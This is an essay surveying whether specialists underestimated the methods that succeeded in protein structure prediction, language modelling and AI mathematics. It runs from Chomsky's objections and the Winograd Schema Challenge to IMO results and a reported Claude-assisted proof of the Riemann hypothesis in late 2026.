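Longhi and colleagues say there is still no comprehensive theory of folding based on physical principles. *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis*, a review from October 2025, describes predicting how a chain folds as it emerges from the cell's machinery as a task for future models. But AlphaFold's approach has become standard for the problem CASP set in 1994. The most successful groups in the 2022 round all based their methods at least partly on AlphaFold 2. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

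### What had the specialists got wrong?

The clearest mistake was about timing. In 2018 AlQuraishi thought programs might get overall shapes right in about four years if the trend continued, though he said there was no real reason to expect that without new ideas. They got most of the details right in two. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) he admitted that he had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade, and that he might even have said it would be impossible without physics-based methods such as simulation. That would have been a claim of inability, but he didn't make it in his 2018 post.

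AlQuraishi's earlier post describes something closer to a dismissal. He had built a program that went directly from sequence information to coordinates, without trying out many candidate shapes, and he wrote that much of the pushback he received was about this. AlphaFold 2 later produced coordinates directly too. But AlQuraishi did not name or quote his critics, and his program had just done badly in the contest, partly because it made less use of related sequences. The critics may have been right about his program even though they were wrong about the general idea of predicting coordinates directly.

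Rose mentions another kind of objection, from researchers who had "proved" that protein folding belongs to a class of problems that no known method is guaranteed to solve in a reasonable time. Rose thought their models of a protein were elegant but too general, and therefore misleading. A result about the hardest possible chains also doesn't show that the structures of natural proteins are hard to predict.

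Some critics also call the result insignificant, complaining, for example, that AlphaFold explains nothing about how proteins fold. Most of these complaints came after the result, but they did not apply a new standard. In July 2018, before DeepMind had won a protein structure prediction contest, Delarue and Koehl had already distinguished the path a chain takes as it folds from the shape it reaches.

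Protein structure is therefore a weak example of experts dismissing the method that succeeded. AlphaFold 2's network was new, but researchers were already using related sequences, known structures and deep learning before DeepMind arrived. Leandro Radusky, a structural biologist quoted by Longhi and colleagues, does remember AlphaFold 2 as "a completely different approach" from what the field had used for decades. Some specialists may still have dismissed learning from data, especially in earlier decades. Delarue and Koehl describe a divide between those who favored physics and those who favored data, but they thought it had been constructive and that each side regularly borrowed from the other.

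## How far did predicting the next word go?

IBM's speech recognizer and its translation program both depended on an estimate of how likely people were to say a given sentence, and large language models start from the same notion. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion under any known interpretation of the term. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, cites the remark as the dominant view among theorists of syntax.

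Chomsky had given his reasons in 1957, when he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He wrote that it was fair to assume that neither sentence, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English. He argued that a statistical model would therefore reject both as equally remote from English, even though any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical.

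Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this only works if a model gives zero probability to everything it hasn't seen. One method of avoiding that dates from 1953, four years before Chomsky's book. Pereira also tested the example with a model that sorts words loosely into 16 classes, which it works out for itself from newspaper text. The probability that word y follows word x is then

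p(y | x) = sum over classes c of p(y | c) × p(c | x)

If "green" usually comes before words of a certain class, and "ideas" belongs to that class, then "green ideas" gets a reasonable probability even if nobody has written it. The model also needs far fewer numbers. With 10,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 100 million entries, while the two class tables together have 320,000. Pereira's model made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

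Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is famous, so it might have appeared in the newspapers used to train the earlier model. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, ruled this out in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* by training a cruder model only on books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky published the sentence. That model still made the sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. The linguist Jon Sprouse and his co-authors have since conceded that Chomsky's example fails, but they still dispute that probability is a sound basis for a theory of grammar.

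Another of Chomsky's arguments has held up better. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she", however many times the speaker says "ever". If a model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, enough "evers" will put the subject out of its range. Norvig accepts this, but points out that it applies only to models of that type. Chomsky allowed in a footnote that some other statistical model might be useful, but wrote that every suggestion he knew of had obvious flaws.

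At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky made a different complaint. He said that people who build statistical models count approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, and he thought this notion of success was new in the history of science. Better predictions can't refute this complaint, because he was claiming that such success is insignificant. Norvig answered that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something scientifically right.

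### What the training rewards

To train a language model, engineers take a large amount of text and have the model assign a probability to every possible next word at each point. They then adjust its parameters to reduce the average, over all positions, of

−log p(next word | preceding words)

If the model gave the actual next word a probability near 1, this number is close to zero. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three and 1/1024 costs ten. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. (Real systems predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

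Here are two models predicting "The letters from Rome were in Italian". One predicts each word from only the previous word, and the other uses all the words before it. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Previous word only | Bits | Whole sentence so far | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| letters | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| from | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Rome | 1/256 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 |
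| were | 1/64 | 6 | 1/4 | 2 |
| in | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Italian | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/8 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **6.4** | | **4.9** |

The second model does better on just two words, "were" and "Italian". To predict "were" instead of "was" after "Rome", it has to connect the verb with "letters", which is grammar. To predict "Italian", it has to have learned a fact about Rome. Predicting the next word of "Anna has two letters and Ben has three, so together they have" requires some inference. Once a model has learned which words are common and which tend to go together, much of its remaining error comes from words like these, and it can reduce that error only by predicting them correctly.

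A model can predict the right word just because it has memorized the sentence or learned a shallow association. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found signs of this in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on text from 8 million websites. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he described telling the model where he grew up and having it fill in the language he spoke fluently. It answered "Greek" for Athens, but "Creole" for Mykonos, a Greek island, and "English" for Hamburg.

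Researchers disagreed about how far next-word prediction could go with more data and larger networks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The New Yorker in 2019 that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus called this claim fundamentally misguided, because people constantly understand words they had not predicted. Sutskever's view was unusual at the time. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, himself included, were surprised that the gains had continued.

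### A test meant to resist statistics

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that a program could not pass by counting words. He proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2010, and in 2012 he published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. In the best-known example, the program must say what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Answering correctly takes much the same knowledge as understanding Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen.

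*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the challenge's designers tried to keep out shortcuts. One candidate sentence said that a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so fast. The designers rejected it because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They also used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" therefore gets half the answers right on average, because it ignores the one word that differs between the paired sentences and changes the answer. People get about 95% right.

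| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Competition, 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 Winograd sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the same sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | 273 of the same sentences | 90.1% |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports the 2018 score and calls it the first to beat chance on that set. Most entrants in 2016 had used hand-built knowledge that covered only the examples the organizers had already published. The two 2019 systems were language models that had learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text. Their developers then trained them further on sentences like those in the test.

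Several people had warned the designers that this might happen. Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis in February 2011, eight years before machines succeeded, to say that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. In 1996, by contrast, he had lowered his opinion of chess only after a machine played it well. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and the system that scored 72.5% was largely a graduate student's work.

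The high scores may also have overstated the models' ability. Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word associations after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that lax scoring and leaks from the training data explained much of the models' remaining success. When they corrected for these problems, the scores of models at the time dropped considerably.

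GPT-3 is a cleaner test of prediction because OpenAI did not train it further on sentences like the Winograd schemas. It scored 88.3% on them in 2020. OpenAI then looked for leaks and found 132 of the schemas in the training text, but accuracy was only 2.6% lower on the sentences it had not flagged. Leakage therefore can't account for most of the improvement over guessing. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that success on the test does not demonstrate common sense, though several of them had expected it to. They added in 2022 that models often failed to choose the right explanation for a correct answer. Current models usually explain these sentences without difficulty.

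### Trophies, grape juice and a moving table

In his 2020 essay, Marcus listed many simple problems that GPT-2 got wrong. It gave five as the total of two trophies plus another, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had presented the month before. He called the model an experiment in whether learning from data is enough, wrote that the experiment had "so far" failed, and recommended investing in different approaches.

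GPT-3 solved many of these problems a few months later. It had the same training objective as GPT-2 and a similar architecture, but used much more text and compute. This is probably the best evidence in the episode for what prediction could do by itself. Marcus and Ernest Davis responded with new failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). When they gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, the model continued, "You are now dead." In another story, it had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. It also answered "I have a lot of clothes" when asked where to find the clothes someone had left at the dry cleaner's.

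They admitted that a different wording could produce the right answer about the juice, but objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. That was a fair complaint about reliability, although they had tested only a few examples, through a colleague, because OpenAI had not given them access.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), predicted that larger models would fix such mistakes as well. In March 2023 someone gave OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, 15 of the problems Alexander had quoted from Marcus. The model answered all of them correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

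Readers immediately objected that the problems had been on the internet for years. One replied that the web pages mostly repeated GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying from them would not have helped. This is only partly right, since Marcus and Davis had also explained what was wrong with each answer. Another reader reworded a couple of the problems, and GPT-4 did just as well. That is better evidence against copying, but the sample is small.

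Marcus had already conceded in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that AI kept getting better at problems he and Davis had used to make it fail. But he still saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, according to a quotation in Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Most of what Marcus had said about particular problems concerned the model he was testing, so later models' successes can't refute it. Those successes do count against his advice to look for a different approach, because the existing one could still improve a great deal in 2020.

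Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further. In a January 2022 interview, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could correctly predict what happens to the object. His example may have leaked into their training data too, but models also handle many variations with trays, carts and boats. Text rarely states the general rule, but it contains many stories in which somebody carries a tray and the glasses on it move too.

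LeCun supported prediction as a method. In the same conversation, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he called filling in blanks "our best shot" at intelligence and said that it had been incredibly successful with language. He wanted machines to learn by predicting video, which nobody had yet made work well. When he returned to the podcast in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model. The comparison doesn't show that his example about tables was right, because a byte of text and a byte of vision can differ greatly in how much information they carry about tables.

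### The octopus

About a month after GPT-3 appeared, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) published *Climbing towards NLU*, whose argument did not depend on how well any particular model performed. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers.

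The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it replies with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't help.

The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate by them, which is usually about something outside language.
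2. A language model learns only from form, which here means the text itself.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the relation between form and the world.
4. A model trained only on form therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that a large part of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn such relations from text. People can talk sensibly about quarks or ancient Rome without having encountered either. Marcus agreed with Bender and Koller that GPT-2 understood nothing, but he rejected the excuse that it had only text to learn from. He wrote that people get rich meanings from text alone all the time, and gave a six-word story about unworn baby shoes as an example. Bender and Koller could answer that those readers had already learned what shoes and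 babies are.

A second reply is that text contains more than form. Bender and Koller claim that nobody could learn what Java programs do from the code alone. But public code includes tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, and they accept that a model might learn some meaning from these if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. Training a model to predict code already favors learning how the tests relate to the rest of the program, because this helps the model predict both.

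Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few color words together with the numbers computers use to represent them, and reported in 2022 that it could then match other colors with their names reasonably well. It had apparently learned from text how colors are related and needed only a few examples to connect them with something outside language. The result suggests that little was missing from what GPT-3 had learned from text, though it doesn't show that GPT-3 knew what red was before it got the examples.

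Bender and Koller also made testable predictions. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which suggested, among other things, punching the bear and running to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that this task was beyond "any pure LM" (language model). That claim was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. Given a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition problem right in OpenAI's tests, and 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17.

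A defender can accept all this and still hold that GPT-3 did not understand addition. Bender and Koller reason this way about translation. They write that a model learning to translate well from unpaired text in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that good translation doesn't require understanding. On that reading, the argument is about the definition of "meaning" and can no longer be used to predict what a model will be unable to do.

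### What researchers believed in 2022

Individual critics may not represent their field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), conducted in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who had.

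| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem this century | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

Respondents in 2022 misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling more than on any other question in the survey. They thought that their field was about evenly divided, but five out of six rejected the statement. Half of them thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as grammatical trees, and 51% thought they would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Respondents had underestimated support for both views. Michael and colleagues suggest that public excitement about large models did not reflect what researchers thought.

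The sample has obvious biases. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, 73% were in universities, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter. Americans were more likely than Europeans to agree that text alone could produce understanding (61% versus 31%).

The 83% did not necessarily expect language models to fail. A single important problem that scaling could not solve would make the statement false. The statement also covered the whole century and only "established existing techniques", so a person could reject it and still expect most of what happened next. The belief that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary looks worse, because no leading language model has needed it so far, although an important problem may yet turn out to require it.

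### Was it prediction alone?

GPT-3 was close to a pure next-word predictor. The systems people use now also begin as networks trained to predict text, but their developers then add several things.

The first addition to next-word prediction was instruction tuning. A model trained only to predict the next word continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in a list. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI paid people to write good responses and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. It then had people rank the model's answers, trained a second network to predict the rankings, and adjusted the model to score well with that network. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This training used very little data compared with the original text, so it probably taught the model few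 new facts and mostly got it to use what it had already learned.

Developers also got models to write out their reasoning. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, so a model that has to answer immediately can't work much out. If it writes down intermediate steps, it can use them to predict what comes next. In 2022, Google researchers showed that giving their PaLM model examples of worked solutions raised its score on school word problems from 18% to 57%. They did not train it any further, so the gain still counts as a result of next-word prediction.

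Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changed the training objective. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepMind had improved AlphaGo's policy network in much the same way. In an unusually clean experiment reported in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained to predict text, skipped instruction tuning, and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew much longer, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length.

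Researchers disagree about how much of this was new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given hundreds of attempts per problem, models without reinforcement learning often solved as many problems as the trained versions, or more. In the models they tested, reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made good solutions more frequent. That is a large practical gain, since a user usually wants one answer. The prediction stage matters so much because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never produces a correct solution.

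Tool use is the addition that looks least like prediction. By 2025 and 2026, leading models could search the web, run programs and use the results. In 2023, people could still get GPT-4 to make mistakes by asking for the third word of a sentence. A model that can write and run a one-line program no longer has to answer such questions unaided.

This partly supports Marcus, whose *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) called for hybrid systems, since a language model that passes a calculation to a conventional program is a hybrid. In a later conversation, the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he discusses why developers are quietly abandoning the idea that scaling is enough and how they compensate. He is right that they stopped relying on larger predictors alone. But the hybrid he proposed in 2020 was "knowledge-driven" and centered on cognitive models, and he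 contrasted it with general-purpose learning and ever more compute. Reinforcement learning is general-purpose learning that uses a lot of compute. Many of the failures he had listed also disappeared before models had either tools or long training in reasoning.

LeCun was wrong about the table, but the overall training method resembles one he had recommended for years. He compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the bulk, learning from labeled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. His reason was that prediction gives a machine something to learn from at every step, while a labeled picture gives it less than ten bits of information and reinforcement learning gives it one number once in a while. Reinforcement learning has turned out to matter more than he suggested.

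Bender and Koller have a better claim than either, at least about current systems. They said in 2020 that their argument did not cover models that learn from more than form, and mentioned photographs, conversations marked as successful or not, and tests of computer code. Developers have since added some version of each. Models learn from people's rankings whether an answer served its purpose, and from running a program what its code does. So someone can think today's models understand language without contradicting the octopus argument. GPT-3 is the harder case for the argument, because it learned from almost nothing but text and could already add.

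## Did mathematics follow the same pattern?

Specialists in machine mathematics recorded unusually precise predictions about which method would succeed. In January 2023, when no AI system could do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one of them estimated, as a percentage, how likely it was that a particular method would produce the first success.

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. According to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. They write their proofs in ordinary language, and human graders give each proof between 0 and 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

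### Formal proofs and prose proofs

A computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a formal language. The most important one here is Lean, which *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean proof can take the form of a series of instructions, each of which changes what remains to be shown. Suppose a program wants to prove that the square of an even number is even:

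1. It takes an even number n and writes it as 2k. It now has to find a whole number m for which n² = 2m.
2. It tries m = k². It would then have to show that 4k² = 2k², which is usually false, so no further instruction can finish the proof.
3. It goes back and tries m = 2k². Both sides are now 4k², so Lean accepts the equality and nothing remains to be shown.

As in Go, the rules determine whether the program has succeeded, so it can practice without a teacher. But in the second step it could have tried any expression, so the program can't go through a list of legal moves. Modern systems use a neural network to suggest promising expressions.

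The other method is to have a general language model reason in prose, as a student would. The model can use whatever it has learned from textbooks, and nobody has to translate the problem into Lean. But a person or another model has to check the proof, and a wrong proof can be as well written as a correct one.

### What the specialists expected

The IMO Grand Challenge, a public call to build an AI that could win a gold medal, proposed to accept only formal proofs. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and reply with a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. The organizers' stated reason was to remove ambiguity about scoring.

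Jason Rute, a specialist in machine learning for theorem proving, thought the rule also reflected a belief about method. In *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), a years-long discussion among Lean users, he wrote in January 2023 that the challenge assumed a computer would have to give formal proofs to do well and to be trusted. He had once been 99% sure that the first computer solutions would be formal, but lowered that to 80% because of Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text.

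The mathematician Johan Commelin replied that ChatGPT had strengthened his belief that he would trust a computer's proof only if it was formally verified. He wrote that ChatGPT was "way too good at bullshitting". He was explaining what evidence he would accept, and did not claim that language models could never find a proof.

Daniel Selsam, who created the Grand Challenge, came closest to claiming that machines could not write prose solutions. Rute recalled that Selsam had once considered them so hard that he said he would resign if a machine managed them. Selsam then joined the discussion to say that "formal is now the underdog", and joked that he had resigned, to take a new job. He argued that making language models bigger reliably made them better at prediction, which reliably made them more capable, whereas formal proving needed a lot of hard work from people who had little incentive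 to do it. He agreed that the models of the time were nowhere near good enough.

Mario Carneiro objected that the models were already so big that only large companies could run them, and that eventually nobody would pay to use them on mathematicians' problems. The next IMO also seemed to support the doubters. In July 2023 one of the contest's graders gave ChatGPT the first problem, and it produced nonsense without guessing the right answer.

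OpenAI had also tried formal theorem proving. A commenter on *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a forum post about that work, had built another prover and made what turned out to be a good suggestion, which was to have the system translate between formal and informal proofs.

### Forecasts of a gold medal

In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI reached gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%.

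Two prominent writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had publicly made similar forecasts. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* quotes their figures as under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky came closer, but one result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* calculates that an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won gold (16% divided by 8%), and Christiano only about 1.1 times as much if none did (92% divided by 84%).

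These forecasts concern only timing, so the discussion among Lean users is better evidence about whether specialists dismissed a method.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The formal method was the first to come close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one below the gold threshold.

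AlphaProof combined a language model with the kind of training DeepMind had developed for AlphaZero. DeepMind first had a language model translate about a million problems from prose into Lean. Many translations were inaccurate, but they could still be useful exercises. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and training made the successful steps more likely. When it faced a hard contest problem, it also practiced on variations of that problem.

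People had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve one. When DeepMind's Eric Wieser announced the result in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that spent three days on one problem could earn a silver medal. He pointed out that the students would have solved far more with three days, but he also congratulated the team on going well beyond anything done before.

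The formal method still looked promising before the next contest. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* suggested that AlphaProof's formal verifier might make it easier to improve by scaling, and noted that AlphaGo had played moves people considered brilliantly creative.

In July 2025, however, two language models reached gold level at the IMO with proofs written in prose. OpenAI tested an experimental model in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, according to its announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. OpenAI hired former medalists to grade the proofs. Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and the IMO's graders marked its work.

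| System | Year | Proofs | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal | Up to 3 days for one problem | 28 (silver) |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | Prose | Two 4.5-hour sessions | 35 (gold) |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Prose | Two 4.5-hour sessions | 35 (gold) |
| Seed Prover | 2025 | Formal | 3 days | 30 (silver) |

OpenAI's developers claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* considers the most impressive thing about the result. The gold was also not an isolated leap, since Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved one problem of medium difficulty when given four attempts and came fairly close on two easier ones.

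The language models, which wrote their proofs in prose, had only a small lead over formal systems, mainly in speed and convenience. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that its Lean-based system, Seed Prover, solved four problems during the contest and completed a fifth afterward. Later that month, the start-up Harmonic announced Lean-checked solutions to the same five problems that the language models had solved.

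The Olympiad result did not win over everyone. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a mathematician imagines a stranger mailing her a purported proof. She would have to spend hours working out whether it was brilliant or nonsensical, whereas a proof assistant could check the logic for her. Commelin raised the same objection, and a gold medal doesn't resolve it, because contest graders already know the solutions.

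### From contest problems to open ones

After the 2025 contest, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He noted that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but allowed that AI developers might overcome some or all of them soon. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he said that the models were "just not that good" in number theory, the field that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

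Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. A model can get the right answer with a flawed argument, so the benchmark doesn't test prose or formal proofs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters' median prediction for the best score in 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. On Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

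By then, language models were solving problems whose answers nobody knew. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, after 88 hours of work. As Awan (2026) discusses in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, the agents built on earlier human research, and a dispute over credit followed.

In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch counted 372 problems that the papers solved or made progress on. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results and reported that most came from a single prompt. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error.

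None of those three came with Lean code, but about 45% of the papers did, according to Buzzard in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He warns that Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is right, because the code may prove something else. He gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary.

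Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were ready. If so, the model found those proofs in prose, and Lean was used afterward to check them. Some mathematicians were already working this way. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes a 2025 result for which people finished the mathematics and then had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

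The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, though many users had probably not updated their numbers.

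Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. By his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he had Claude and himself trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and he guided them to the right situation for applying those ideas to the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gave one example. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related hypothesis. If a polynomial of degree D has N zeros, each repeated M times, then N × M can't exceed D, so a large M puts a tight limit on N. M depends on derivatives, so it has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million.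 Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

The timeline of this work runs from October 6, when OpenAI released a result, to November 16. Alpöge published only the Lean version, about 17 million lines long, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the right statement, which experts had already vetted as part of Lean's standard mathematics library. Several independently written programs checked the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein separately confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked a version of about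 76,000 lines that appeared five days after the original.

Lean's main role was therefore to check the proof. The ideas that Alpöge describes came from discussion, analogy and a broad knowledge of number theory, not from a search through Lean instructions. Lean may also have helped to find details of the argument, since each failed check shows exactly where a step needs repair, and an argument this long must have needed many repairs.

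### A correct proof that nobody had read

For years, people complained that language models wrote proofs that read well but might be wrong. The Riemann proof is correct, but at first nobody could read it. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses that he had isolated from the full argument.

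Buzzard had discussed this kind of proof a few weeks earlier in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He wrote that the deepest AI proofs typically came with a poorly written paper or none at all, and often with a Lean version that did little to show where the new ideas were. He cited Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, on some new record-setting elliptic curves. These came only with equations, whereas the people who found the earlier record had explained it geometrically.

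Buzzard thinks it was mostly unfair of some people on social media to accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts by suddenly valuing understanding over theorems. The dates support him, since William Thurston argued in a well-known 1994 essay that human understanding was the point of mathematics. But Buzzard concedes that a few years ago many of his colleagues would have agreed that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

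### Which method won?

The method that specialists had doubted won narrowly at the IMO. Selsam was right that language models would benefit from a general effort to improve them, while formal proving needed special work. But language models then learned to do much of that work themselves, and by late 2026 they were writing millions of lines of Lean. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

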